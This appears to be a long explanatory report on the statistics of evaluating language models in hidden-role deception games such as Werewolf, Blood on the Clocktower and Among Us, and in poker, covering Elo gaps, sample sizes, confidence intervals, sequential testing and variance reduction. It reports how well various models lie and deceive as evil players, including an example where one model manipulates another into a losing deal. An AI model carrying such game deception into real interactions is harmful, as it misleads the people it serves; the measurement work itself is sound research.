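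| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 ± 70 | 66% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium setting | 1555 ± 49 | 60% | 42% |

Pro leads Flash by 136 points, enough to win 69% of their games. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the lead has a margin of error of about 79 points, so it is probably real. Opus leads Flash by 62 points with a margin of error of 85, so it may not be better than Flash.

Nearly all of Pro's lead seems to come from its games on the good team, where its win rate was 21 percentage points higher than Flash's, compared with only 3 points higher on the evil team. The One Night experiment replaced the werewolves and left the villagers unchanged, so it tested the side on which these models differ least. A 3-point advantage is well within the experiment's interval of −10 to +9.

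The evil-side figures are uncertain, however. In the earlier copy of the leaderboard, Pro had won 22 of its 40 games as evil (55%), and its advantage over Flash in that role was 14 points, with a margin of error of 19. By May the advantage had dropped to 3 points. Pro's advantage on the good side was 20 points in the earlier copy, with a margin of error of about 16, and 21 points in May. There is therefore reasonably strong evidence that Pro is better than Flash on the good team, but its advantage as a liar could be zero or substantial.

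Blanco reports that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in Patel's games comes from playing the good side, where OpenAI's models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. On the evil side, Blanco reports that the two companies' models are almost level.

The older source, *Among Them* (2025), reports 640 games modelled on the video game Among Us. Eight models played in every combination of impostors, who kill, and crewmates, who do tasks and try to vote the impostors out. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best impostor, with 41 wins in 80 games, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best crewmate, with 64 wins in 80. Overall, impostors won 39.4% of games and crewmates won 60.6%. At those rates, if all eight models had been equally good impostors, there would still be about a one in seven chance that at least one of them would win 41 or more games. If they had been equally good crewmates, the chance that at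 least one would win 64 or more would be roughly one in 400. The models therefore clearly differed in skill as crewmates, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's lead as an impostor may only have been luck.

Models do differ noticeably as liars. Impostor win rates varied widely in Fu's games, and on Clocktower Radio the 27 entries won between 17% and 63% of their games as evil. Kimi K2.6 won 62% and GPT-5.2 on its medium setting won 60%, compared with 42% for Flash. If the One Night experimenter had chosen Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.2 as the replacement werewolf, the result might well have been different.

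A model's general reputation is a poor guide to such a choice. *SocialGym* (2026), which covers five families of social games, found that the two sides of a hidden-role game require different skills, and that models rank differently in bluffing games than they do overall. In the bluffing games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came third, and the 27-billion-parameter version came last. The differences between the bluffing and overall rankings were too large to be explained by noise in the ratings.

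### Which explanations survive

The One Night experiment had too few games to detect a small gap, but that doesn't explain the contrast with Patel's result. A gain of 430 Elo points would raise a werewolf team's win rate from 41% to about 89%, a change that would be easy to detect in 133 games. If Pro's entire 136-point lead on Clocktower Radio had carried over to its play as a werewolf, its win rate would have risen to about 61%, also well outside the interval. Either that lead comes mostly from Pro's play on the good side, or something about One Night Ultimate Werewolf, such as the card swaps, shrank it by more than half.

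The choice of models accounts for much more. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash was already on Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard in January, so the One Night experiment compared models of nearly the same age. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. In Patel's games, Astra was also 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, after six months of progress at OpenAI. On Clocktower Radio, which also has whole teams playing the same game, the leads over Flash were only 136 and 62 points. This suggests that a large part of the 430 points comes from Astra being a much better player, though the disagreement over GPT-5.4 is a reason not to subtract one leaderboard's figures from another's.

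Kaggle's leaderboard is further evidence that Flash was a strong player for its time. Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on 22 January 2026, ranked by what Kaggle calls an Equilibrium Rating. If Flash was close to the best werewolf then available, a replacement had little room to improve on it. The ranking doesn't show how much room there was, because first and second place could be 5 points apart or 500.

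The strength of the opponents may also have mattered. Flash always played the village in the One Night experiment, and players who judge every speaker about equally badly, like the insensitive villager in Costa and Vicente's formula, make good and bad liars look alike. Flash won 60% of its games on the good team on Clocktower Radio, exactly the average for all models, so it isn't an especially poor judge in that game, but it may not judge as well after five rounds of talk and a single night. To find out, the experimenter would have needed to change the villagers while keeping the werewolves the same.

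Patel describes a game in which the opponents' judgement clearly did matter. Opus 5.5 played evil, and Opus 4.6 played good. One good player was the Saint, and evil would win at once if the village executed the Saint. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but one of the other evil players would become the new Demon if the old one died. This player joined in accusing the Demon and proposed that, if the game continued after the execution, the village should execute the Saint next, because the Saint must have been lying. The game would continue anyway, because this player would become the new Demon. The Saint, played by Opus 4.6, called this a fair deal. A more careful player might have asked whether an evil role could also keep the game going after the Demon died.

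It is harder to tell how much the gaps depend on the information a game provides. In Clocktower, several days of votes and night-time powers let a careful team compare claims with later events. One Night Ultimate Werewolf has a single vote, so nobody can test a claim by executing someone and seeing what happens. Good reasoning would plausibly help more in Clocktower, while skilled liars in One Night would come closer to pooling play, in which they behave just as villagers would. But more information can help a liar too, as it did when the Undertaker's honest report made the village trust Astra's Demon. The two games also differ in length, number of players and card swaps, and the One Night experiment varied only which models played the werewolves, so the results don't isolate the effect of information.

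The contrast can't be mainly due to dilution from replacing a single seat instead of a whole team, because the One Night experiment also replaced every starting werewolf. Skill may also fail to show when one model fills a whole team. In *SocialGrid* (2026), another game based on Among Us, six open-weight models met in 30 match-ups, with one controlling all the crewmates and another all the impostors. The players got full help with finding their way around, so that poor navigation wouldn't hide their social reasoning. The crewmates' votes were still close to chance, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

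The crewmates also rated their trust in each player from 0 to 1. The Brier score, the average squared distance between these ratings and the truth, was around 0.33 for most models facing GPT-OSS-120B as the impostor. Random ratings would do equally well, and under the usual definition of the score, a player who always answered 0.5 would do better, at 0.25. In an analysis of 64,184 votes, the most common mistake was trusting players because they seemed to be completing their tasks, which an impostor can easily fake. This mistake accounted for 46.7% of the votes.

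Coordination may help a team more when its members need to plan together. Astra's Baron had to volunteer for execution, and its Demon had to accept the offer, before the village could confirm the story. A single Astra on a team of weaker models might have had no partner that would go along with the plan. To measure this effect, an evaluator would have to put the same model in one evil seat and then in all of them, against the same opponents, which none of these experiments did.

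## How many games are needed to detect a real difference?

An evaluator can calculate how large a difference an experiment is likely to detect before anyone plays. The calculation depends on the number of games, the players' win rates and two error rates that the evaluator chooses. The One Night Ultimate Werewolf experiment, for example, was likely to detect only a change of about 13 percentage points or more in the werewolves' win rate.

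### Significance level and power

The significance level is the probability that a test reports a difference between two players who are equally good. Evaluators usually set it at 5%. Statistical power is the probability that the test reports a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Evaluators usually choose 80%, so the test misses a real difference of that size one time in five.

Suppose that two models each play n games against the same opponents, with true win rates p1 and p2. The difference between their observed win rates has a standard error of

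√([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n).

If the models are equal, the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so the evaluator reports a difference only beyond that line. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would cross the line only half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. To cross it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting p1 − p2 equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of games each model must play:

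n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/(p1 − p2)².

If the two models play each other instead, the evaluator only has to tell one win rate p from 50%. The total number of games is then

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))²/(p − 0.5)².

| Win rates to tell apart | Elo lead | Games for each model against common opponents | Total games head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 14 | 9,800 | 4,900 |
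| 50% and 55% | 35 | 1,560 | 780 |
| 50% and 60% | 70 | 385 | 195 |
| 50% and 70% | 147 | 90 | 47 |
| 50% and 80% | 241 | 36 | 20 |

Detecting a lead of 35 points takes 780 games if the two models play each other, but 3,120 in total if their win rates are measured separately. Head-to-head play needs fewer games because there is only one win rate to estimate and every game counts for both models. In a hidden-role game, this works only if each model fills a whole team and the two swap sides. An evaluator who changes the model in one seat and compares the win rates before and after needs all 3,120 games.

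Published calculations agree closely with the first formula. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives 796 observations per condition to distinguish 50% from 57%, and the formula gives 793. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 393 per group to detect an effect about as large as the difference between 50% and 60%.

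*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general sample-size formula for tests made of questions. In one of its examples, 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, whereas telling a 50% win rate from 53% takes about 4,350 games per model. Games that end in a win or a loss are much noisier than the test in this example, which assumes that questions earn partial scores, that there is no randomness in the answers and that both models tend to find the same questions hard.

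Playing too few games also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. If two models with true win rates of 50% and 55% play 100 games each, the test has only about an 11% chance of detecting the difference. To reach significance, the observed difference must be at least 14 points, nearly three times the true one. An evaluator who runs experiments of this size and publishes only significant results will therefore exaggerate small differences.

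### Attenuation and the cost of games

The number of games needed varies inversely with the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. If coin flips decide a share e of the results, the gap shrinks and the number of games grows roughly as 1/(1 − e)². If lies reverse a share e of the results, the number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

A 200-point Elo lead normally takes 27 head-to-head games to detect. The evaluator needs 78 games if coin flips decide 40% of the results, and about 725 if lies reverse 40% of them.

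Patel's games of Blood on the Clocktower cost about $52 each, including software development. At that price, the 780 games needed to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% cost about $40,000. If coin flips decided half of the results, the 55% win rate would fall to 52.5%, and detecting that edge would take about 3,140 games and cost more than $160,000. A 430-point lead costs much less to detect. A player with that lead wins 92% of the time and has about an 85% chance of winning at least eight games out of nine, which is enough to be statistically significant. Nine games cost less than $500.

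### Ten Werewolf matches per pair

In 2025 the French startup Foaster tested seven language models on a six-player version of Werewolf, with one model playing the two wolves and another the four villagers. Each pair of models played ten matches, with roles balanced across the series. The Decoder reported ten games per role, which would make 420 games in all, but it also gave a total of 210, which matches ten games for each of the 21 pairs.

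Ten matches say little about a pair. Suppose that one model wins seven of them. One way to find the true win rates compatible with this is the Wilson interval, which contains every p that satisfies

|0.7 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

If a player wins a ten-game series 7–3, the 95% confidence interval for their true win rate runs from 40% to 89%, so the loser could be the better player. An 8–2 result isn't significant either, because two equal players produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. Only 9–1 and 10–0 are significant, and a player needs a true win rate of about 92% to have an 80% chance of reaching either.

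Each model played 60 matches across all opponents. GPT-5 won 58 of them (96.7%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 38 (63.3%). Their Wilson intervals, 89% to 99% and 51% to 74%, don't overlap, so GPT-5's first place is secure. The order in the middle of the table is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and GPT-5-mini have Elo ratings of 1188, 1176 and 1173, and each rating has a margin of error of at least 88 points after 60 matches. The separate ratings for wolves and villagers are even less certain, since they rest on about 30 matches each.

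The ordinary 95% interval, calculated from the standard error, would put GPT-5's true win rate between 92% and 101%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is close to normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated data with known success rates. With 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. After ten wins in ten games, the ordinary interval has zero width, as if the player could never lose, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

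Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method first treats every win rate as equally likely. After w wins and l losses, the probability distribution for the true rate is Beta(1 + w, 1 + l), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For seven wins in ten, it runs from 39% to 89%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Miller recommended the ordinary interval only for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. The disagreement therefore matters mainly for small tests, which include most experiments with lying games. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the ordinary interval becomes safe, and point out that the alternatives are just as easy to compute.

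### Fifteen games of Avalon with human players

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) tested an Avalon player named GRAIL against people. GRAIL uses a language model to talk and a separate probabilistic model to track who is likely to be evil. Three copies of GRAIL and one student made up the good team, and two other students played evil. Each group of students also played a game in which OpenAI's o4-mini replaced GRAIL. The order of the two games was random, and nobody told the students beforehand that some players were AI agents.

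The good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). If chance alone divided these 14 wins between the two sets of games, the split would be at least this uneven 6.6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.066). Rahimirad and colleagues report a p-value of 0.054 from their own test, and their Bayesian analysis gives a 96.7% probability that GRAIL is better.

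Bowyer and colleagues warn that Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, so it misses real differences more often than its 5% level requires. Their Bayesian method gives a probability of about 98% that GRAIL has the higher win rate, and a 95% interval of about 3 to 64 percentage points for the difference. GRAIL is probably the better team-mate, but we can't tell whether its advantage is slight or very large.

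The paper also calls GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. Ten wins in 15 games are compatible with a true win rate from 42% to 85%, so GRAIL's team may win only half its games or fewer against such opponents. Even if the true rates were 67% and 27%, detecting the difference would take 21 games with each agent by the first formula.

In the games between AI agents, teams consisting entirely of GRAIL won 60 of 80, and teams of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 won 57 of 80 against the same opponents. The difference is 3.75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If the true difference is 3.75 points, detecting it would take about 2,200 games per team.

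Rahimirad and colleagues also mixed GRAIL with a weaker agent, ReCon. Four ReCon players won 20% of their 40 games. Replacing one of them with GRAIL raised this to 22.5%, a single extra win, and replacing all four raised it to 67.5%. If these rates are accurate, an evaluator would need about 14 games per team to detect the effect of replacing the whole team, and about 4,200 to detect the effect of replacing one player. The figure for one player is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of one win, but testing models one seat at a time could require far more games.

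### Results that move together

The formulas so far assume that results are independent, but teammates win or lose together. If each game of Werewolf has six villagers, 100 games produce 600 villager results but only 100 independent ones.

If each game yields m results and the correlation between any two of them is r, the required number of results grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r.

For six villagers who share every victory, r is 1 and the design effect is 6. An evaluator who overlooked this would report margins of error too small by a factor of about 2.4 (√6). Votes are less correlated. Suppose five villagers vote in each game and their votes have a correlation of 0.3 because they all heard the same lies. The design effect is then 2.2, so 500 votes from 100 games carry as much information as about 227 independent votes.

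Miller measured the same problem in a reading test with several questions on each passage. Accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it had seemed.

Games that share players also form groups. In the Avalon study, the same students faced both GRAIL and o4-mini, so the two sets of 15 games were not independent of each other, which Fisher's test requires. Comparing the two agents within each group of students would account for how well those students lied. For the questionnaires, Rahimirad and colleagues merged each participant's three ratings of the same kind of agent into one data point because they came from the same person.

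When the grouping is complicated, evaluators can use simulation to find the sample size they need. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each candidate sample size, using the variation seen in a pilot. Power, the share of those datasets in which the test found the effect, was 93% with 456 attempts and 97% with 608.

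### Too few opponents

Playing more games against the same opponents eventually stops helping, because the difference between two models changes with the opponent. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, adapted Miller's formula to this case. If two models each play K games against each of M shared opponents, the smallest difference they can detect with 80% power is

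δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σA²/K + σB²/K)/M).

Here σA² and σB² are the variances of each model's results against a fixed opponent, and ω² is the variance across opponents of the difference between the models. Increasing K shrinks the two σ² terms but does not change ω².

Suppose the difference between two evenly matched models varies across opponents with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With eight opponents and 150 games against each, the smallest detectable difference is 11.4 points. Doubling the games against each opponent lowers it only to 10.7 points, while doubling the number of opponents, which also brings the total to 2,400 games per model, lowers it to 8.1.

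Mammadli and colleagues ran ten language models through five simple games from economics, with 300 repetitions of each pairing. The share of differences they could detect levelled off at about 150 repetitions, and some games never separated the models reliably. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among several battlefields, nearly all the models spread it evenly and scored about the same. Ranking 95% of pairs in the same order as the full set did took 200 repetitions in Colonel Blotto but only 20 in Cournot Duopoly, where two competing firms choose how much to produce. The required sample can therefore vary greatly between games with the same players, though these numbers don't carry over to Werewolf because none of the five games involves conversation.

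When an evaluator correlates two scores across models, as in Fu's comparison of nine models, statistical power also depends on the number of models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* gives about 29 as the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power. Few tests of lying games include that many models.

### Unbalanced roles

In eight-player Werewolf with two werewolves, a model assigned a random role is a werewolf in one game out of four. An evaluator who wants 385 werewolf games from each model therefore has to run 1,540 games per model, or assign the roles deliberately.

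Unbalanced roles can also make identical players' win rates differ. Under the usual rules on Game Arena, the village won 73.4% of games when the same model filled every seat. Suppose one copy of this model plays for the village in 80% of its games and another copy in 60%. Their expected win rates are 64% and 55%. With about 430 games each, the evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between them. More games would make this false finding more likely, so the evaluator has to balance the roles or compare win rates role by role.

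### Many pairs at once

A table of seven models contains 21 pairs. If all seven are equally good and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, about one pair will appear to differ by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which compared people and models in a strategic game, used a threshold of 0.007 for its seven planned comparisons.

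For 21 pairs the threshold is 0.0024, which replaces the 1.96 in the formula with about 3.04. Telling 50% from 60% then takes about 740 games per model instead of 385. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next smallest with 0.05/20 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the risk of even one false positive below 5%, but it finds at least as many real differences.

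*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, applied this kind of correction to a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. An evaluator who names a single comparison before the first game, such as whether the new model beats the old one, doesn't need the correction. Skipping it is harder to justify when the evaluator has picked the most striking of 21 results.

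### Stopping when ahead

Evaluators often watch the score as games finish and stop once one player is clearly ahead. If they apply the ordinary test at ten evenly spaced points, two equal players have about a 19% chance of showing a "significant" difference at least once, instead of 5%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators also stop because the budget runs out or a provider withdraws a model.

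Developers of chess programs constantly test small changes and want to drop the bad ones quickly, so they use a better method, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every game. Suppose there are no draws, and the first hypothesis is that the new version wins 50% of games and the second is that it wins 55%. A win is 0.55/0.50 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095, to a running total. A loss adds ln(0.45/0.50), or −0.105. The developer accepts the second hypothesis when the total reaches 2.94 and the first when it reaches −2.94. These limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the chance of accepting the wrong hypothesis at about 5%, whichever one is true.

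This test takes about 530 games on average if one of the two hypotheses is true, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 1,080. If the true win rate is halfway between the hypotheses, at 52.5%, the total drifts in neither direction and the average rises to about 860 games. Some tests run far longer than the average. In *SPRT questions*, Blass posted a test of the chess program Stockfish that was still undecided after 233,707 games. The new version's lead was about 1.3 Elo points, which fell between the two hypotheses of that test.

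The evaluator must choose hypotheses that suit the expected gap. Testing 0 points against 3 takes more games than testing 0 against 5, because the test has to decide which hypothesis fits better, and this is harder when they are closer together. This puzzled Grant in *A question about SPRT*, who expected a smaller gain to be easier to prove. *sprt and margin of error*, a discussion with Linscott, includes a test that ran longer than it needed to because the gap was large. One version of the chess program Komodo looked a move deeper than the other, and it scored 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws before the test stopped, though the result was overwhelming long before game 273. Linscott explained that Stockfish's settings suit small improvements, and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would choose different ones.

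Evaluators of language models can't simply copy the test settings used in chess. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, gives an example that tests a difference of 0 Elo points against one of 5. Without draws, that takes about 25,600 games on average, which would cost more than $1.3 million at Patel's price. An evaluator who can run only a few hundred games could test 0 against 70 points instead, but the result wouldn't establish whether smaller differences are real.

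In Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the test estimates unknown quantities, such as the draw rate, from the results so far. It also scores games in pairs, which accounts for the correlation between the two results and saves a substantial number of games. Two Werewolf games with the same deal and the teams swapped would form a natural pair.

Other methods let the evaluator stop at any time without choosing a rival hypothesis. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* uses one that works like a bet. For example, an evaluator could start with an imaginary $1 and bet a fifth of the current sum on player A in every game, at even odds. If the players are equal, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Declaring A better on reaching $20 therefore carries at most a 5% risk of error, whatever the reason for stopping. If A wins 60% of games, this takes about 150 games on average.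 A fifth is the best stake for a 60% win rate, but nobody knows the win rate beforehand, so the paper's method adjusts the stake as results come in.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test of fixed length. At each point, they calculate the probability that the test would end in a significant result if the players were equal from then on. Suppose an evaluator plans 780 games and A leads 240 to 160 after 400. A needs 418 wins for significance, or 178 of the remaining 380, and would get at least that many 90% of the time if the players were equal from then on. When the players are equal throughout, this probability starts at 5% and on average neither rises nor falls, so it reaches 90% in at most 5.6% of tests. Stopping at 90% and declaring a difference therefore raises the false positive rate only slightly.

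*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach and recommends stopping once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. It argues that the conclusions hold whatever the stopping rule, because they depend only on the data and the starting assumptions. This is correct about how to update beliefs, but it doesn't limit how often an evaluator will declare one of two equal players better. An evaluator who stops as soon as A is 97.5% likely to be the better player will make that mistake far too often. Stopping at a chosen precision is much safer, since near 50% it takes about 385 games to measure a win rate to within 5 points, whoever is ahead. The method also assumes that the model stays the same, but a provider may update it during a long test.

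Even when a test is valid, the score at an early stop tends to exaggerate the lead, because a player who has just crossed the line is probably having a lucky run. Fishtest therefore uses a separate formula to estimate the Elo difference from a finished test. How many games early stopping saves also depends on the gap in skill. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests of language models, warns that two models of similar ability may need almost the full set of questions.

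## How can each game be made to yield more information?

An evaluator who can't run more games can often remove some of the luck from the games already planned. Statisticians call this variance reduction, because individual results scatter less around the expected result, which stays the same. The number of games needed is proportional to the variance. Some methods require only control over the deal or over who plays which side. The most powerful one also requires knowing how at least one player makes its random choices.

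### Role swaps

Having two models play each match twice, switching sides in between, removes the bias that unbalanced roles cause. It can also reduce variance. Suppose two equally good models play Werewolf under the usual rules on Game Arena, where the village won 73.4% of games. If a coin flip assigns the sides, each result is a 50-50 event with a variance of 0.25. If each model plays each side exactly half the time, the variance is 0.734 × 0.266, or 0.195, so the evaluator needs 22% fewer games. Under the revised rules, where the village won 56.7%, the reduction is only 2%.

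### Paired seeds

Game software shuffles cards and roles with a random number generator, and the number that starts the generator is called the seed. An evaluator who reuses a seed with a different player gets the same deal again. Let A and B be the results of two players on the same deal, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

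The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two players tend to win on the same deals, and zero if they play unrelated deals. If both results have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − r), so pairing reduces the number of games needed for the same precision by a fraction r.

The two games have only the deal in common, so r can't exceed the share of the variance that the deal explains. Suppose half of all deals give either player an 80% chance of winning and the other half give 20%. The overall variance is 0.25 and the deal accounts for 0.3², or 0.09, so r is 0.36. If the chances are 60% and 40% instead, r is only 0.04. The One Night Ultimate Werewolf experiment was close to the first case, and its pairing saved about a third of the games.

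A larger experiment gained much less. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf with the model deepseek-chat. They built a belief tracker, a separate program that estimates each player's likely role from claims, votes and deaths. In the main comparison, they played each of 200 seeds twice, once with these estimates in every player's prompt and once without. The village won 39.0% of games with the tracker and 20.5% without it. On 58 seeds the village won only with the tracker, and on 21 it won only without it.

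These figures imply that the village won both games on 20 seeds and lost both on 101, which gives a correlation of about 0.1. Pairing therefore narrowed the 95% margin of error on the 18.5-point improvement only from 8.8 points to 8.3. Pairing probably helped so little because the same model played all nine seats, so moving a werewolf from seat two to seat five changes little apart from the speaking order. The seed also doesn't control the conversation.

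Gao and colleagues tested a prompt with a stronger instruction to follow the tracker. With 80 games per version, the village's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, and they concluded only that the change had brought no reliable improvement. By the sample-size formula, detecting a real drop of that size would take about 1,480 games per version. Gao and colleagues also repeated the main tracker condition with the same player instructions but many more games running at once. The village won 30.0% of those 100 games instead of 39.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

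The most puzzling result from Gao and colleagues comes from two sets of 150 games. The village won 25.3% when only its own members saw the tracker's estimates, but 31.3% when only the werewolves did. The second figure is 10.8 points above the win rate with no tracker, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would be significant as a single planned comparison. But it was one of several comparisons, and they treated these games as exploratory and did not correct for that. They also left the cause of the main improvement unresolved. Players chose the tracker's top suspect only about 21% of the time, and the prompt without estimates kept the layout designed for them, which may have made that version worse. A run with shuffled estimates in the same layout would help show whether the improvement came from the information in the estimates or from a comparison prompt weakened by its layout.

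One behaviour did appear to change in the game logs. The witch, a villager who can poison one player, used the poison in 29 games without the tracker and hit someone on its own side in 22 of them. With the tracker, the witch used it in 11 games and made that mistake in 4.

### Duplicate poker and the human matches

The deal matters far more in poker, where a player with two aces usually wins chips whatever their skill. Duplicate poker combines role swaps with paired seeds, so two tables play the same cards with the sides reversed. Organisers used this design in January 2017, when Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. According to the university's *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, the professionals were paired, with one in each pair receiving the cards the computer held against the other, and one of the two playing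 in a separate room. The luck of the cards cancels out only to the extent that both tables play a hand the same way. Once one player folds where the other calls, the rest of the hand differs.

The match was long because an earlier one had been inconclusive. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante* reports that the organisers therefore made the rematch 50% longer.

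Libratus won the 120,000-hand rematch by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, put the margin at 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, significant at the 99.98% level. They note that the organisers had fixed the number of hands in advance, so everyone played all 20 days regardless of when the result became clear.

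Poker takes so many hands because results vary widely from one hand to the next. In simulated no-limit matches, Burch and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand. With that much variation, the standard error after 80,000 hands is roughly 13/√80,000, or 0.046 big blinds per hand, which is 4.6 per 100 hands. Claudico lost at about twice that rate. The method Burch and colleagues proposed would have given the same precision after about 7,800 hands.

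### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, adjusts the result of each hand for luck. It needs an estimate of how much each situation is worth and the probabilities of each random event's possible outcomes. The rules of poker give the probabilities for the cards. If one of the players is a program, its developers also know how often it chooses each action in each situation, so AIVAT can adjust for the luck in those choices too.

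In a toy game between a program and a language model, each player puts in 2 chips. The model always holds a king, and the program gets an ace or a queen with equal probability. With an ace, the program always bets 2 more chips. With a queen, it bluffs half the time by betting 2 more chips, and otherwise it checks and loses its original 2. When the program bets, the model calls half the time and folds otherwise, but the evaluator doesn't know the model's strategy.

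Suppose that the evaluator's value estimates happen to be exactly right. An ace is worth 3 chips to the program on average, because it wins 4 if the model calls and 2 if the model folds. Bluffing with a queen is worth −1 and checking is worth −2, so a queen is worth −1.5 before the program decides. The evaluator then makes two adjustments:

- Before the deal, the hand is worth the average of 3 and −1.5, which is 0.75. An ace is 2.25 chips better than that, so the evaluator subtracts 2.25 from the result. After a queen, the evaluator adds 2.25.
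- With a queen, the program's position is worth −1.5 before it chooses. Bluffing turns out to be half a chip better than that, so the evaluator subtracts 0.5 after a bluff and adds 0.5 after a check.

| Hand | Probability | Chips won by the program | Luck in the card | Luck in the choice | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, model calls | 1/4 | +4 | +2.25 | 0 | +1.75 |
| Ace, model folds | 1/4 | +2 | +2.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
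| Queen, bluff, model calls | 1/8 | −4 | −2.25 | +0.5 | −2.25 |
| Queen, bluff, model folds | 1/8 | +2 | −2.25 | +0.5 | +3.75 |
| Queen, check | 1/4 | −2 | −2.25 | −0.5 | +0.75 |

The chips and the adjusted results both average 0.75 when weighted by probability. But the variance falls from 7.9 to 2.75, so the evaluator needs about a third as many hands. The remaining variance comes from the model's calls and folds, which the evaluator can't correct for without knowing how often the model calls.

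AIVAT also uses hidden cards. The model can't see the program's card, so it would have responded to the bet the same way whether the card was an ace or a queen. The evaluator can therefore average over both. The program bets with an ace twice as often as with a queen, so a called bet counts as 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × (−4), or 1.33 chips, whichever card the program held. This averaging, together with a matching correction for the program's choice to bet or check, cuts the variance in the toy game to about 0.08, roughly a hundredth of the original.

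### Why bad value estimates do no lasting harm

For an event with possible outcomes a, each with probability p(a) and estimated value v(a), the amount that the evaluator adds to the result is

Σ p(a)v(a) − v(the outcome that occurred).

The second term is v(a) with probability p(a), so its average is Σ p(a)v(a), which equals the first term. So the correction averages zero whatever the values are, as long as the probabilities are right and the evaluator set the values without looking at the hand.

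We can check this with badly wrong estimates. Suppose the evaluator values an ace at −1 and a queen at +1, and makes no correction for the bluff. It then adds 1 chip after every ace and subtracts 1 after every queen. The average is still 0.75, because aces and queens are equally common, but the variance rises from 7.9 to 13.4. With bad estimates the evaluator needs more hands, but neither player is favoured, and a player can't raise its expected score by playing to suit the estimates.

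Burch and colleagues tested how much the quality of the estimates matters in Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game designed for research. When the program played against itself and the estimates came from its own strategy, correcting for the cards and one player's choices reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. When the opponent instead called or raised at random, the estimates were less accurate and the reduction was 48% to 75%, depending on whose strategies the evaluator knew.

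Full no-limit hold'em is too large to compute exact values, so AIVAT used estimates from a heavily simplified version of the game. Over a million hands, it cut the standard deviation by 68%, so the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. MIVAT, an older method that corrects only for the luck of the cards, cut it by 18%, which saves about a third of the hands. Better estimates help further. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that AIVAT worked even better with DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

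### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

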